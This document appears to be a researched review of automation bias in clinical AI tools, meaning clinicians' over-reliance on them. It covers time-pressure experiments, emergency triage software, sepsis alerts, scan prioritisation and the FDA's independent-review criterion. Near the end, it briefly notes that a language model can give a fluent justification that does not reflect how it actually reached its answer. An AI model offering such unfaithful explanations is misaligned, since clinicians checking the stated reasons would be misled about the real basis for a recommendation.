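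Rosbach and colleagues reported these averages without a significance test because so few cases were left to compare. The errors varied widely within each group of 19. The average error was 8.4 points larger under time pressure, but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, again treating the cases as independent, runs from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. The errors may therefore have been no larger with the countdown.

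Rosbach and colleagues think that the errors grew because hurried experts relied on the AI more. They measured reliance by how far an expert's estimate moved between the two rounds, compared with how far it remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the expert's estimate from the round without AI. If an expert first estimated 20 per cent, the AI estimated 40 per cent and the expert then chose 30 per cent, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

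Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge in *Stuck on Suggestions*, their 2026 analysis of the same experiment, that the measure records how far an estimate moved but not in which direction. An expert who went from 20 to 10 when the AI's estimate was 40 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice.

Because the two estimates were made two weeks apart, an expert who ignored the AI but happened to say 25 the second time instead of 20 would also score 0.25. Without AI, experts were less accurate when they estimated against the countdown. If their hurried estimates also varied more between occasions, measured reliance would rise under time pressure even if nobody gave the AI more weight.

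The 2026 analysis also used a statistical model that takes direction into account. It predicts each final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's estimate, with a weight for each. Across all images, the weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. They were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. If the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4 points higher without the countdown and about 5 points higher with it.

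Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, because the experts moved towards the AI's number without adopting it. Anchoring would explain how errors could get larger without becoming more frequent. Time pressure would pull many estimates slightly further towards the AI, but few of them would cross the 25 per cent line. But even if the AI's estimate was 40 points from the expert's, an extra weight of 0.07 would move the final estimate by only about 3 points. The difference in the 38 cases was 8 points, so chance may account for much of the difference.

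A weight close to a half isn't excessive in itself. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way. General practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved a little over halfway, on average. However, the pathology experts should have been more selective. They gave inaccurate AI estimates less weight than accurate ones, but still moved towards them.

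More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers grouped participants into four bands, from under five years in the field to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up. The difference between the top and bottom bands would be 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown, though only two participants were in the bottom band. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI somewhat less, while those who felt confident using the AI relied on it more.

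The countdown barely changed how confident the experts felt when they had the AI's help. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper with the same measurements, reports average confidence of 3.65 on a five-point scale without the countdown and 3.63 with it. A clinician in this position would feel no extra doubt to prompt a second look. The paper also reports that reliance rose under time pressure, but this is the same result from the same 28 people and adds no independent support.

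### Performance with and without advice

The best-supported claim is that time pressure lowers performance in general. When the pathology experts worked without AI, their average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. This increase was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. With AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

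The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points when experts had time and by 3.1 points when they did not. The experiment was too small to establish that the AI helped hurried experts more, but the figures show why they might reasonably rely on it more. An expert whose own estimates get worse under time pressure, while the AI's stay the same, ought to give the AI more weight, but will then also give it more weight when it is wrong.

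Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a clearer decline in a simulated security check. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each. Some worked alone, and others had either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but it harmed only the people working alone when the advice came after their own inspection.

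In most conditions, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone. Those participants failed to use good advice, and halving their time did not fix this, whereas Rice and Keller's participants did better when hurried. So a hospital can't assume that a rushed clinician will at least follow a good tool. The order of the advice seems to matter for clinicians too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university department's account of a recent study, reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

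The largest clinical experiment on time pressure tested literature searching rather than automated advice. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses to answer 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement. Participants answered first from their own knowledge and again after searching the medical literature, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. After each question, they rated whether they had had enough time.

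| Time pressure that participants reported | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |

Under high pressure, participants corrected fewer of their wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones. They also became less confident. The hurried pathologists, who were shown a number they could agree with, did not lose confidence.

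The search system returned articles without recommending an answer, so these errors are not automation bias. They are more like the errors a clinician makes when checking advice against other evidence. The experiment suggests that a hurried check finds fewer errors and sometimes replaces a good answer with a bad one. Both effects make it less useful to tell a busy nurse to verify the software's advice.

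The deadline's true effect could be smaller than the fall from 28.6 to 10.3 points suggests. The researchers assigned the time limits at random, but the table groups answers by how much pressure people said they felt. Someone who has failed to find an answer is likely to report too little time, and hard questions lead to both more failures and more reports of pressure. The participants who reported high pressure had also done slightly worse before they started searching.

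### From the laboratory to the triage desk

All the experiments that varied time used artificial deadlines. A countdown allows the same few seconds for each image and then stops the work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A triage nurse can also spend four minutes on a worrying patient and make up the time on the next three. The nurse may then follow wrong advice mostly for patients who look straightforward, and a fixed countdown can't reproduce that pattern. The alien puzzles were slightly closer to real working conditions, because participants had to treat as many patients as they could in a session and could overrun the time for any one patient.

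Participants also had little chance to gather new evidence. The pathologists saw an image without the patient's history, which Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge may have made them less careful than usual. The doctors in Pakistan had a written case and whatever they could look up. Neither group could examine or question a patient. This could make automation bias look worse in an experiment than it is at the bedside. It could also hide some of the harm from time pressure, because a hurried nurse loses the chance to examine and question patients, which the participants never had.

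The simulated tools may make automation bias look stronger or weaker than it is in practice, and it is hard to tell which. Frequent errors let researchers observe many bad decisions in a short session, but they also give alert participants a reason to distrust the tool. Errors are rarer in real triage, so a nurse may have stopped looking for them. On the other hand, a nurse who has used a tool for a year may know its weak points, while the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began. People may also be more careful when their decisions could harm a patient, which was impossible in these simulations.

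The pathology experiment measured only commission errors. The eye-tracking study found large omission errors but did not vary time pressure. The pathology experiment was also too small to establish how often hurried experts give up right answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 7 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 1,350 aided estimates in each condition, compared with the 280 that Rosbach and colleagues had. They would need more if the same few experts supplied all the estimates.

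## What happens when triage tools are used on real patients?

In a field study of about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments, patients moved through faster after nurses began using triage software, and the nurses got better at recognising who would need critical care. Unlike the laboratory experiments, field studies take place in working departments with real patients. But they rarely record what a clinician would have decided without the software, so they can show that a tool helped overall but not how often people followed its wrong advice.

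### Emergency department triage

In the study by Taylor and colleagues that Cheng summarises, three emergency departments in one US health system adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after at each site. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic analysis of the same departments, describes how the tool works. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate three risks: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two risks is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended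 level with a short written explanation, and can choose a different level.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. High-urgency patients gained the most, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news account of the study.

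The main change in the ratings was that staff rated many more patients as low-urgency, which meant they could be treated quickly without a bed. Chest pain became more common among these patients. This may be an improvement, since most chest pain is not a heart attack and level 3 patients often wait longest, but these are also the patients to check for under-triage. The researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so they could not tell whether better triage led to better health. If staff rated a patient level 4 and sent them home, and the patient had a heart attack the next week, the data would probably not show an error.

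The before-and-after comparison is also weaker because its two 180-day periods fall in different seasons, which bring different illnesses. The researchers acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected the results. Staggering the start dates helps, but three sites are too few to remove the problem.

The departments did not use the time saved for checking. They handled 9.6 per cent more visits in the second period, and Levin and colleagues report that they added no staff or space. If the number of triage nurses stayed the same, each had about 9 per cent less time per patient. It is unclear how many of the extra visits would have happened without the tool. Still, a hospital has a strong financial reason to use the saved time to see more patients. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, estimate that the three departments' operating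 margin rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if costs rise in step with visits.

Other field evidence on triage is more limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of work published between 2020 and 2025, includes only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients. The later *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compared an AI-assisted system with two standard triage scales, using 6,000 patients for each method, and found shorter waits and fewer medical errors with the AI-assisted system. The study was observational, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about cause.

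*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates of 2 to 17.2 per cent, depending on the study and how strictly it defined the error. None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to the software, but this is only partly reassuring. In one study, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found that no patient's safety had suffered, but a true rate as high as 13 per cent could still produce no cases in a sample that small.

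Nurses also make many triage errors without software. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) cite mis-triage rates of 15 to 33 per cent in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*. A tool can therefore make a fair number of mistakes and still improve on current practice.

### Why agreement rates are not enough

Hospitals can easily count how often nurses accept a tool's rating, and people often present the result as a sign of quality. For example, *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) cites agreement of 76 to 92 per cent between AI recommendations and expert nurses as evidence that the software makes triage more consistent. But a department that uses its tool well and one that uses it badly can have the same agreement rate. In the invented example below, each department sees 1,000 patients, and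 the software rates 900 of them correctly.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Right ratings accepted | 860 | 810 |
| Wrong ratings accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Right ratings overridden | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong ratings corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Agreement with the software | 90% | 90% |
| Patients rated correctly in the end | 920 | 820 |

Nurses in both departments accept 900 of the software's ratings. Compared with accepting every rating, their overrides improve the results in department A and worsen them in department B. Telling the two departments apart requires knowing the correct rating for each patient.

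To identify automation bias, researchers need more than the full table. They also need each nurse's unaided judgement, ideally recorded before the software's rating appears. Department A's nurses accepted 40 wrong ratings. If they would have rated 30 of those patients correctly on their own, the software probably caused 30 of the errors. If they would have rated only five correctly, most of the 40 patients were hard to rate, and the software did little additional harm. Even with the unaided judgements, nurses will sometimes have been justified in relying on the software when they changed a right rating to a wrong one.

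Taylor and colleagues knew which patients later died in hospital, went to intensive care or needed emergency surgery, which gave them an approximate standard for judging triage ratings. Nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. Because a nurse who accepted every rating would do exactly as well as the tool, the high-agreement nurses must have made useful corrections, so as a group they were not just accepting its ratings. The low-agreement nurses' overrides made the results worse on balance, which looks more like disuse than automation bias.

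Jikguard reports that the researchers thought the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, and so known when to side with the tool. The study therefore does not establish that agreeing more makes a nurse better. Those nurses may also have made some errors by following the tool that they would not have made alone, but the study cannot show how many, because nurses could see the recommendation when they chose their ratings.

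*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* describes a study at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York. Triage nurses recorded whether they expected each adult patient to be admitted, and the researchers compared their answers with a model's. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports the results for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and the model 85.4 per cent. Of the patients who were admitted, the nurses identified 64.8 per cent and the model 70.8 per cent. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

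For this task, a nurse who deferred to the model would usually have been justified. But the nurses in this study received no advice from the model, so the study can't show whether nurses would come to rely on it too much. Admission also differs from urgency. A patient with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted but may safely wait an hour. Someone who needs immediate treatment for a severe allergic reaction may go home the same evening. An average over 46,912 visits could also hide a few patients for whom the nurse's observation mattered a great deal.

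*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a way to look for such patients. It uses records of 3,617 people who came to an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or gut, a condition for which doctors have a well-tested risk score. Some patients have the same recorded data and therefore get the same score. If physicians' decisions still distinguish those who turn out to need treatment from those who don't, the physicians know something that the score leaves out, perhaps from how the patient looks. If everyone in a department agreed with the score, that knowledge would be lost.

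Some hospitals may already hold the records needed to test directly for automation bias. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, a Massachusetts hospital system uses a tool called KATE that analyses the nurse's triage entries and raises an alert if a different urgency level may fit better. If the hospital system keeps the nurse's original level, KATE's level and the final level, researchers could count how often an alert changed a right rating to a wrong one. TechTarget reports that the hospital system had to overcome nurses' scepticism of AI, and sceptical nurses may dismiss alerts, so the count might be low. KATE could still cause omission errors, since a nurse who gets no alert may take that as confirmation of the original rating.

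Override rates also depend on who is reviewing. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* describes a telephone line where emergency physicians reviewed the recommendations that nurses reached with decision-support software. Among callers who then came to the emergency department, the physicians had agreed with the recommendation in 5,705 cases and changed it in 2,759, about a third. They had raised the urgency for 1,103 callers and lowered it for 1,656. It is hard to tell whether these changes were right. The callers whose recommendations the physicians changed were no more or less urgent on arrival than the others, but that comparison combines callers rated more urgent with callers rated less urgent. If the physicians were right about both groups, the differences could cancel out. The figures also leave out callers who stayed at home, including those for whom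 a lower rating was the right advice.

It is also hard to decide what the correct rating was, and Sibilio and colleagues point out that there are no standard criteria. Later events such as intensive care are a reasonable substitute, but triage can change them. If a nurse rates a patient level 2, early treatment may keep the patient out of intensive care, and the good rating then looks like over-triage.

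### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis software works in the background, recalculating each patient's risk from the medical record and alerting staff when the risk passes a threshold. The best-known failure is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the 2021 evaluation that Sánchez describes. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives its AUC in that evaluation as 0.63. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model also raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 elsewhere.

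One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion. Its alerts would then agree with clinicians most often in cases where clinicians learned the least from them.

TREWS, another sepsis system, did better. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of sepsis software, lists a prospective evaluation of TREWS at five hospitals with about 590,000 patients. TREWS had an AUC of 0.88, and about 27 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 12 per cent for the first Epic model. The review still names a high false alarm rate as the main limitation of TREWS.

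The 2022 research on TREWS also looked at how quickly clinicians responded to alerts. Response time is closer to what matters for patients than accuracy alone, because an alert can't help until someone acts on it. But clinicians may go first to patients who already look very ill, which would make a quick response seem less beneficial than it is. They may also respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, but records seldom include a nurse's sense that a patient "looks bad".

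Response times are also weak evidence of automation bias, because the system is meant to prompt fast treatment when an alert is correct. The bias would show up in patients whom clinicians treated for sepsis because of a false alert, and in patients with sepsis whom they overlooked because no alert came. An acceptance rate can help detect responses to false alerts if the share of correct alerts is known. If 27 of 100 alerts are correct and clinicians act on 60, at least 33 of those actions follow a false alert. Acting may still be sensible if it means drawing blood for a test, but less so if it means giving strong antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them.

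In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and ran the old version silently alongside it. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

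| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model was better than the old one at every site, but about three-quarters of the patients it flagged at the best site, and seven-eighths at the worst, did not have sepsis. The burden looks heavier when nurses use the model to tell whether a patient is about to get worse, because it produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 scores above the threshold to find one that correctly predicted sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for the same patient and testing the model locally before relying on it. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more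 than 100 organisations still had the old one.

The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some of the most urgent patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the model caught only 42 to 54 per cent of cases. A triage nurse who takes the absence of an alert as a good sign would be most mistaken in that first hour, when the model's scores may not be usable yet.

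Correct alerts typically came before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation. The median lead ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 at another. That lead could matter, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. But clinicians at all four sites were receiving the new model's alerts during the study. Some may have ordered the tests because of an alert, so the lead time does not show when they would have recognised sepsis without the alerts.

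Clinicians' responses to the alerts could even have raised the number of alerts counted as correct. Patients counted as having sepsis if they had signs of organ failure, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a clinician responded to a false alert by ordering a culture and starting antibiotics, a patient with organ failure from another cause would meet this definition, and the alert would count as correct. This probably did not happen often, because the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its level before the new model, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

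Wong and colleagues tested the model itself, so their results can't show whether clinicians over-relied on it. To look for omission errors, researchers could compare sepsis patients whom the model fails to flag with similar patients from before the hospital had alerts. If the unflagged patients now wait longer for antibiotics, staff have probably come to depend on the alert. A hospital can find the comparison group by running the model in the background for some months before showing anyone its output, as happened with the old version.

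### Imaging tools that reorder the reading list

Software that looks for strokes and bleeding on brain scans raises a similar question about the cases it misses. It checks each scan as it arrives and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the software seems to change only the order. When a patient has a large bleed, reading that scan first can get them treated half an hour sooner, which is vital.

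A scan that the software wrongly leaves unflagged may wait longer than it would have without the software. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read and a patient with a small bleed is fourth in line, so the radiologist would reach that patient's scan after 15 minutes. If the software misses the bleed and moves three later scans ahead of it, the wait becomes 30 minutes. This delay would occur even if the flags had no effect on how carefully the radiologist read each scan.

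Automation bias would add a separate harm if the radiologist saw that a scan had no flag and searched it less thoroughly. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment seem to have done this when the AI had not marked a cancer. The effect may differ in size for brain scans, because reading them is a different task and a prioritisation tool may show less on the screen than a tool that marks cancers.

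A hospital that reports only its average time to treatment would miss both harms. The average can improve even when unflagged patients wait longer, if flagged patients gain more time than unflagged ones lose. In a useful field study, independent experts would reread the scans to find the bleeds and strokes that the software failed to flag. The study would then compare how long those patients waited, and how often radiologists missed the finding, with and without the software. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a radiologist missed a bleed because the software didn't flag it or because it was hard for both people and software to see.

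### How many devices have outcome evidence?

A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use a tool or not, then counted deaths and disability, would avoid much of this difficulty. It would not measure how many errors came from automation bias, but its results would include any patients harmed by over-reliance as well as those the tool saved.

Evidence from real patients is rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 per cent) to registered prospective trials, though they also classed four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve of the 34 trials had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients,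 such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently, while 28 measured accuracy or a similar stand-in for such outcomes and three measured aspects of hospital workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. About three-quarters of the 34 trials were also small, enrolling 500 people or fewer. If 5 per cent of 500 patients are urgent and a tool catches 90 per cent of them, it misses two or three people. That is too few to show whether clinicians had become worse at finding the patients a tool misses.

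Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge limits to their count. They looked for registered trials linked to the devices but did not systematically search for unregistered studies, so their figures leave out evidence for some tools, including companies' unpublished tests. They also did not compare AI devices with other medical devices, many of which also reach the market without outcome trials. They did not record how autonomous each device was or how closely a clinician supervised it, so nobody can use their data to identify the tools most likely to cause automation bias. They counted only authorised devices, so the 1,357 exclude decision support that falls outside the FDA's authority.

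## How does the FDA decide whether a clinician can independently review an output?

The FDA considers what the maker intends the software to let a clinician do, and whether the clinician will have enough information and time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this test because there is too little time, however clear the information is. Even when there is enough time, software can fail if the maker leaves out too much of the basis for its recommendations.

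### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on drugs and medical devices, sets four criteria for software to fall outside the legal definition of a device. The last criterion is about independent review. The text of the law on the US government's govinfo site joins the criteria with "and", so software with a medical purpose is a device unless it meets all four. The table puts the criteria in plain words, with examples based on the guidance the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026.

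| Criterion | What the maker must intend | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Using one blood pressure result | Detecting an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing |
| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a patient's symptoms and discharge summary | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
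| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A ranked list of treatments | An instruction to give one particular treatment |
| 4 | It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them | Treatment options with the guidelines behind them | Options without the factors that produced them |

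Criterion 1 depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Similarly, vital signs from one visit generally do not form a pattern, while hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do. So triage software that uses one set of vital signs can meet Criterion 1, but ward software that tracks the same signs hourly may not.

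Tools that detect bleeding on brain scans fail Criterion 1 because they analyse images, so they would be devices even if radiologists had ample time to check the outputs and a full explanation of how the tools worked. Independent review can therefore determine a tool's status only if the tool works from the text and individual results in a patient's record.

For Criterion 3, the FDA counts nurses as health professionals, along with doctors, pharmacists and others licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Advice to a triage nurse can therefore meet the criterion, unlike advice to patients or their carers.

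The FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product separately. For example, an emergency-department program might list guideline treatments for pneumonia and also sound an alarm for stroke. If the list meets all four criteria, the statute bars the FDA from regulating it as a device, even though the alarm is a device. When the FDA assesses the alarm, it may still consider how the list affects the alarm.

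### What the clinician needs to know

Under Criterion 4, a clinician may give the software's recommendation some weight, as long as the maker does not intend it to be the main basis for the decision. The FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion by providing four kinds of information, either on the screen or in the accompanying labelling. One of the agency's examples, software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure, shows what each kind involves.

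The maker should first state the intended use, including who will use the software and for which patients. In the kidney example, the intended user is a health professional with the time and training to understand the treatment guidelines. The maker should then identify the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. The kidney software uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record.

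Next, the maker should describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the general method, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning. It should also describe the data, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and give the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom the software performs unevenly or has not been tested. The kidney software lists the guidelines it follows, and those guidelines describe the studies behind them.

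Finally, the output should include information about the individual patient and about what is not known. The kidney software shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

In the case of the woman with the heart attack, such information could have shown the nurse what the rating left out. The nurse might also have learned from a description of the testing that the software did worse with vague complaints, and from the patient-specific output that nobody had yet recorded a heart tracing.

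A hospital can teach the nurse much of this before the shift, because the intended use, the inputs and the test results are the same for every patient. But the nurse can compare a patient's rating with the patient only at the desk, and an urgent decision leaves the least time for that step.

More information does not always make review easier, as some users of the COVID-19 admission tool found. To avoid information overload, the FDA recommends putting the details most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available as needed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that developers may struggle to balance openness with ease of use, especially for complex algorithms.

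The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets Criterion 4. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online industry meeting on 11 March, an FDA official said the agency has no specific recommendations for such tests. It may still ask for test results when it doubts that a product meets the criterion. Companies therefore have to choose their own measure of success. They might ask nurses to explain why the software gave a rating, or plant wrong ratings and count how many the nurses catch. The second test would reveal far more about automation bias, but nothing in the guidance encourages companies to use it.

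These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not the algorithm is a trade secret. According to the same official, software built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, may also meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. That could be hard to establish, because a language model can produce a fluent justification that does not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A clinician who checks that justification has not reviewed the real basis. A clinician can check a recommendation more reliably when the model quotes a guideline and links to the passage.

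### Two tools that fail without any urgency

The FDA's example of a mammography tool shows that ample time alone isn't enough for independent review. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the findings in her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for a health professional. It meets Criterion 1 because it uses the written report rather than the image, and Criterion 3 because it offers a list of options rather than an instruction. The FDA states that the use is not time-critical and the professional should have enough time and training to assess the studies behind the recommendations.

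The labelling gives the software's purpose, users and patients, and the professional knows that the maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software still fails Criterion 4 for three reasons. The maker does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. It doesn't say whether the development and test data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so a professional can't tell whether the results apply to other patients. And the software does not show which variables most influenced the recommendations.

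Suppose the tool suggests an extra ultrasound scan for a 45-year-old woman. Her doctor has a week to consider the suggestion but can't see whether it comes from her family history, her breast density or a misread phrase in an old report. On a strict reading of the example, each of the three gaps matters, and saying that the tool was trained on 100,000 cases doesn't fill any of them.

Two other examples differ almost only in what the maker discloses. In both, the software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for a patient, and the decision is not time-critical. One tool ranks cancer drugs and can meet Criterion 4. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and warnings from the drugs' labels. The other tool ranks treatments for depression, and the FDA counts it as a device. It does not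 provide the full study reports, identify the closest matches, or include the warnings.

### Urgency as a rule or a factor

The FDA also looks at the level of automation and the urgency of the decision, because it believes automation bias increases when people don't have enough time to consider other information. But its two descriptions of the role of urgency are not quite consistent.

In its advice on stating the intended use, the FDA writes that it "does not consider software functions intended for a critical, time-sensitive task" to meet Criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the output. This reads like a rule, but on the next page the agency seems to treat time pressure as one factor among others. It writes that it "considers" the level of automation and the time-critical nature of the decision when it determines whether software allows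 independent review.

Independent review is possible only if the clinician has enough time before acting to examine the basis for the recommendation and compare it with other information. If the FDA treats urgency as one factor among several, a company can argue that good design has made this review very quick. But if urgency is a rule, software fails the test whenever the time available falls below some cut-off, however quick the review is.

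Suppose a tool suggests that a confused patient may have low blood sugar and shows the single reading behind the suggestion. The nurse has to act within a few minutes but can repeat the finger-prick test in one minute. If the FDA treats urgency as one factor to weigh, the maker can reasonably argue that the nurse can review the basis for the suggestion, but if urgency alone rules a tool out, this one fails because low blood sugar is an emergency.

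The two passages are compatible if the FDA weighs the circumstances to decide whether a task is time-critical, and then fails any software used for a time-critical task. Its answers at the March meeting fit this reading. Officials said that neither an acute-care setting nor use on intensive-care patients by itself makes software a device, and that an alert can be non-device decision support if it leaves the professional enough time to consider its basis. These answers all concern whether a decision is time-critical, and none describes a time-critical tool that passes.

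The examples in the guidance also suggest that software for time-critical use fails Criterion 4. In its list of device functions, the FDA describes eleven as time-critical, including the alarm for sepsis or stroke. In all three examples of how software can meet Criterion 4, it states that the use is not time-critical. A cautious company would therefore treat urgency as disqualifying. It could argue for another approach, since the guidance isn't binding and the statute doesn't mention urgency in Criterion 4, but it would have no published example to rely on.

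### No time limit and no automation scale

The FDA does not define "time-critical", and Covington lists the term's meaning among the questions that the guidance leaves open. The guidance's examples give only rough bounds. A prediction about the next 24 hours can count as time-critical, while one about the next 90 days can escape oversight. The examples between those bounds do not follow a clear pattern.

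One program that the FDA classes as time-critical uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need to go into hospital. The FDA does not say how far ahead the program predicts. Yet its examples of software that can be non-device include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. A doctor would presumably choose the fluid the same day. The FDA may treat the second program differently because it offers several options and the doctor has a few hours to choose, but the agency does not explain why.

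The period a prediction covers differs from the time available for a decision. If a tool predicts that a patient will develop a pressure sore within 24 hours, a nurse could spend ten minutes reviewing the reasons before ordering a special mattress, and the delay would do little harm. If a tool predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, the heart attack may happen in the next ten minutes. An official at the March meeting acknowledged that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail Criterion 4. The outcome depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

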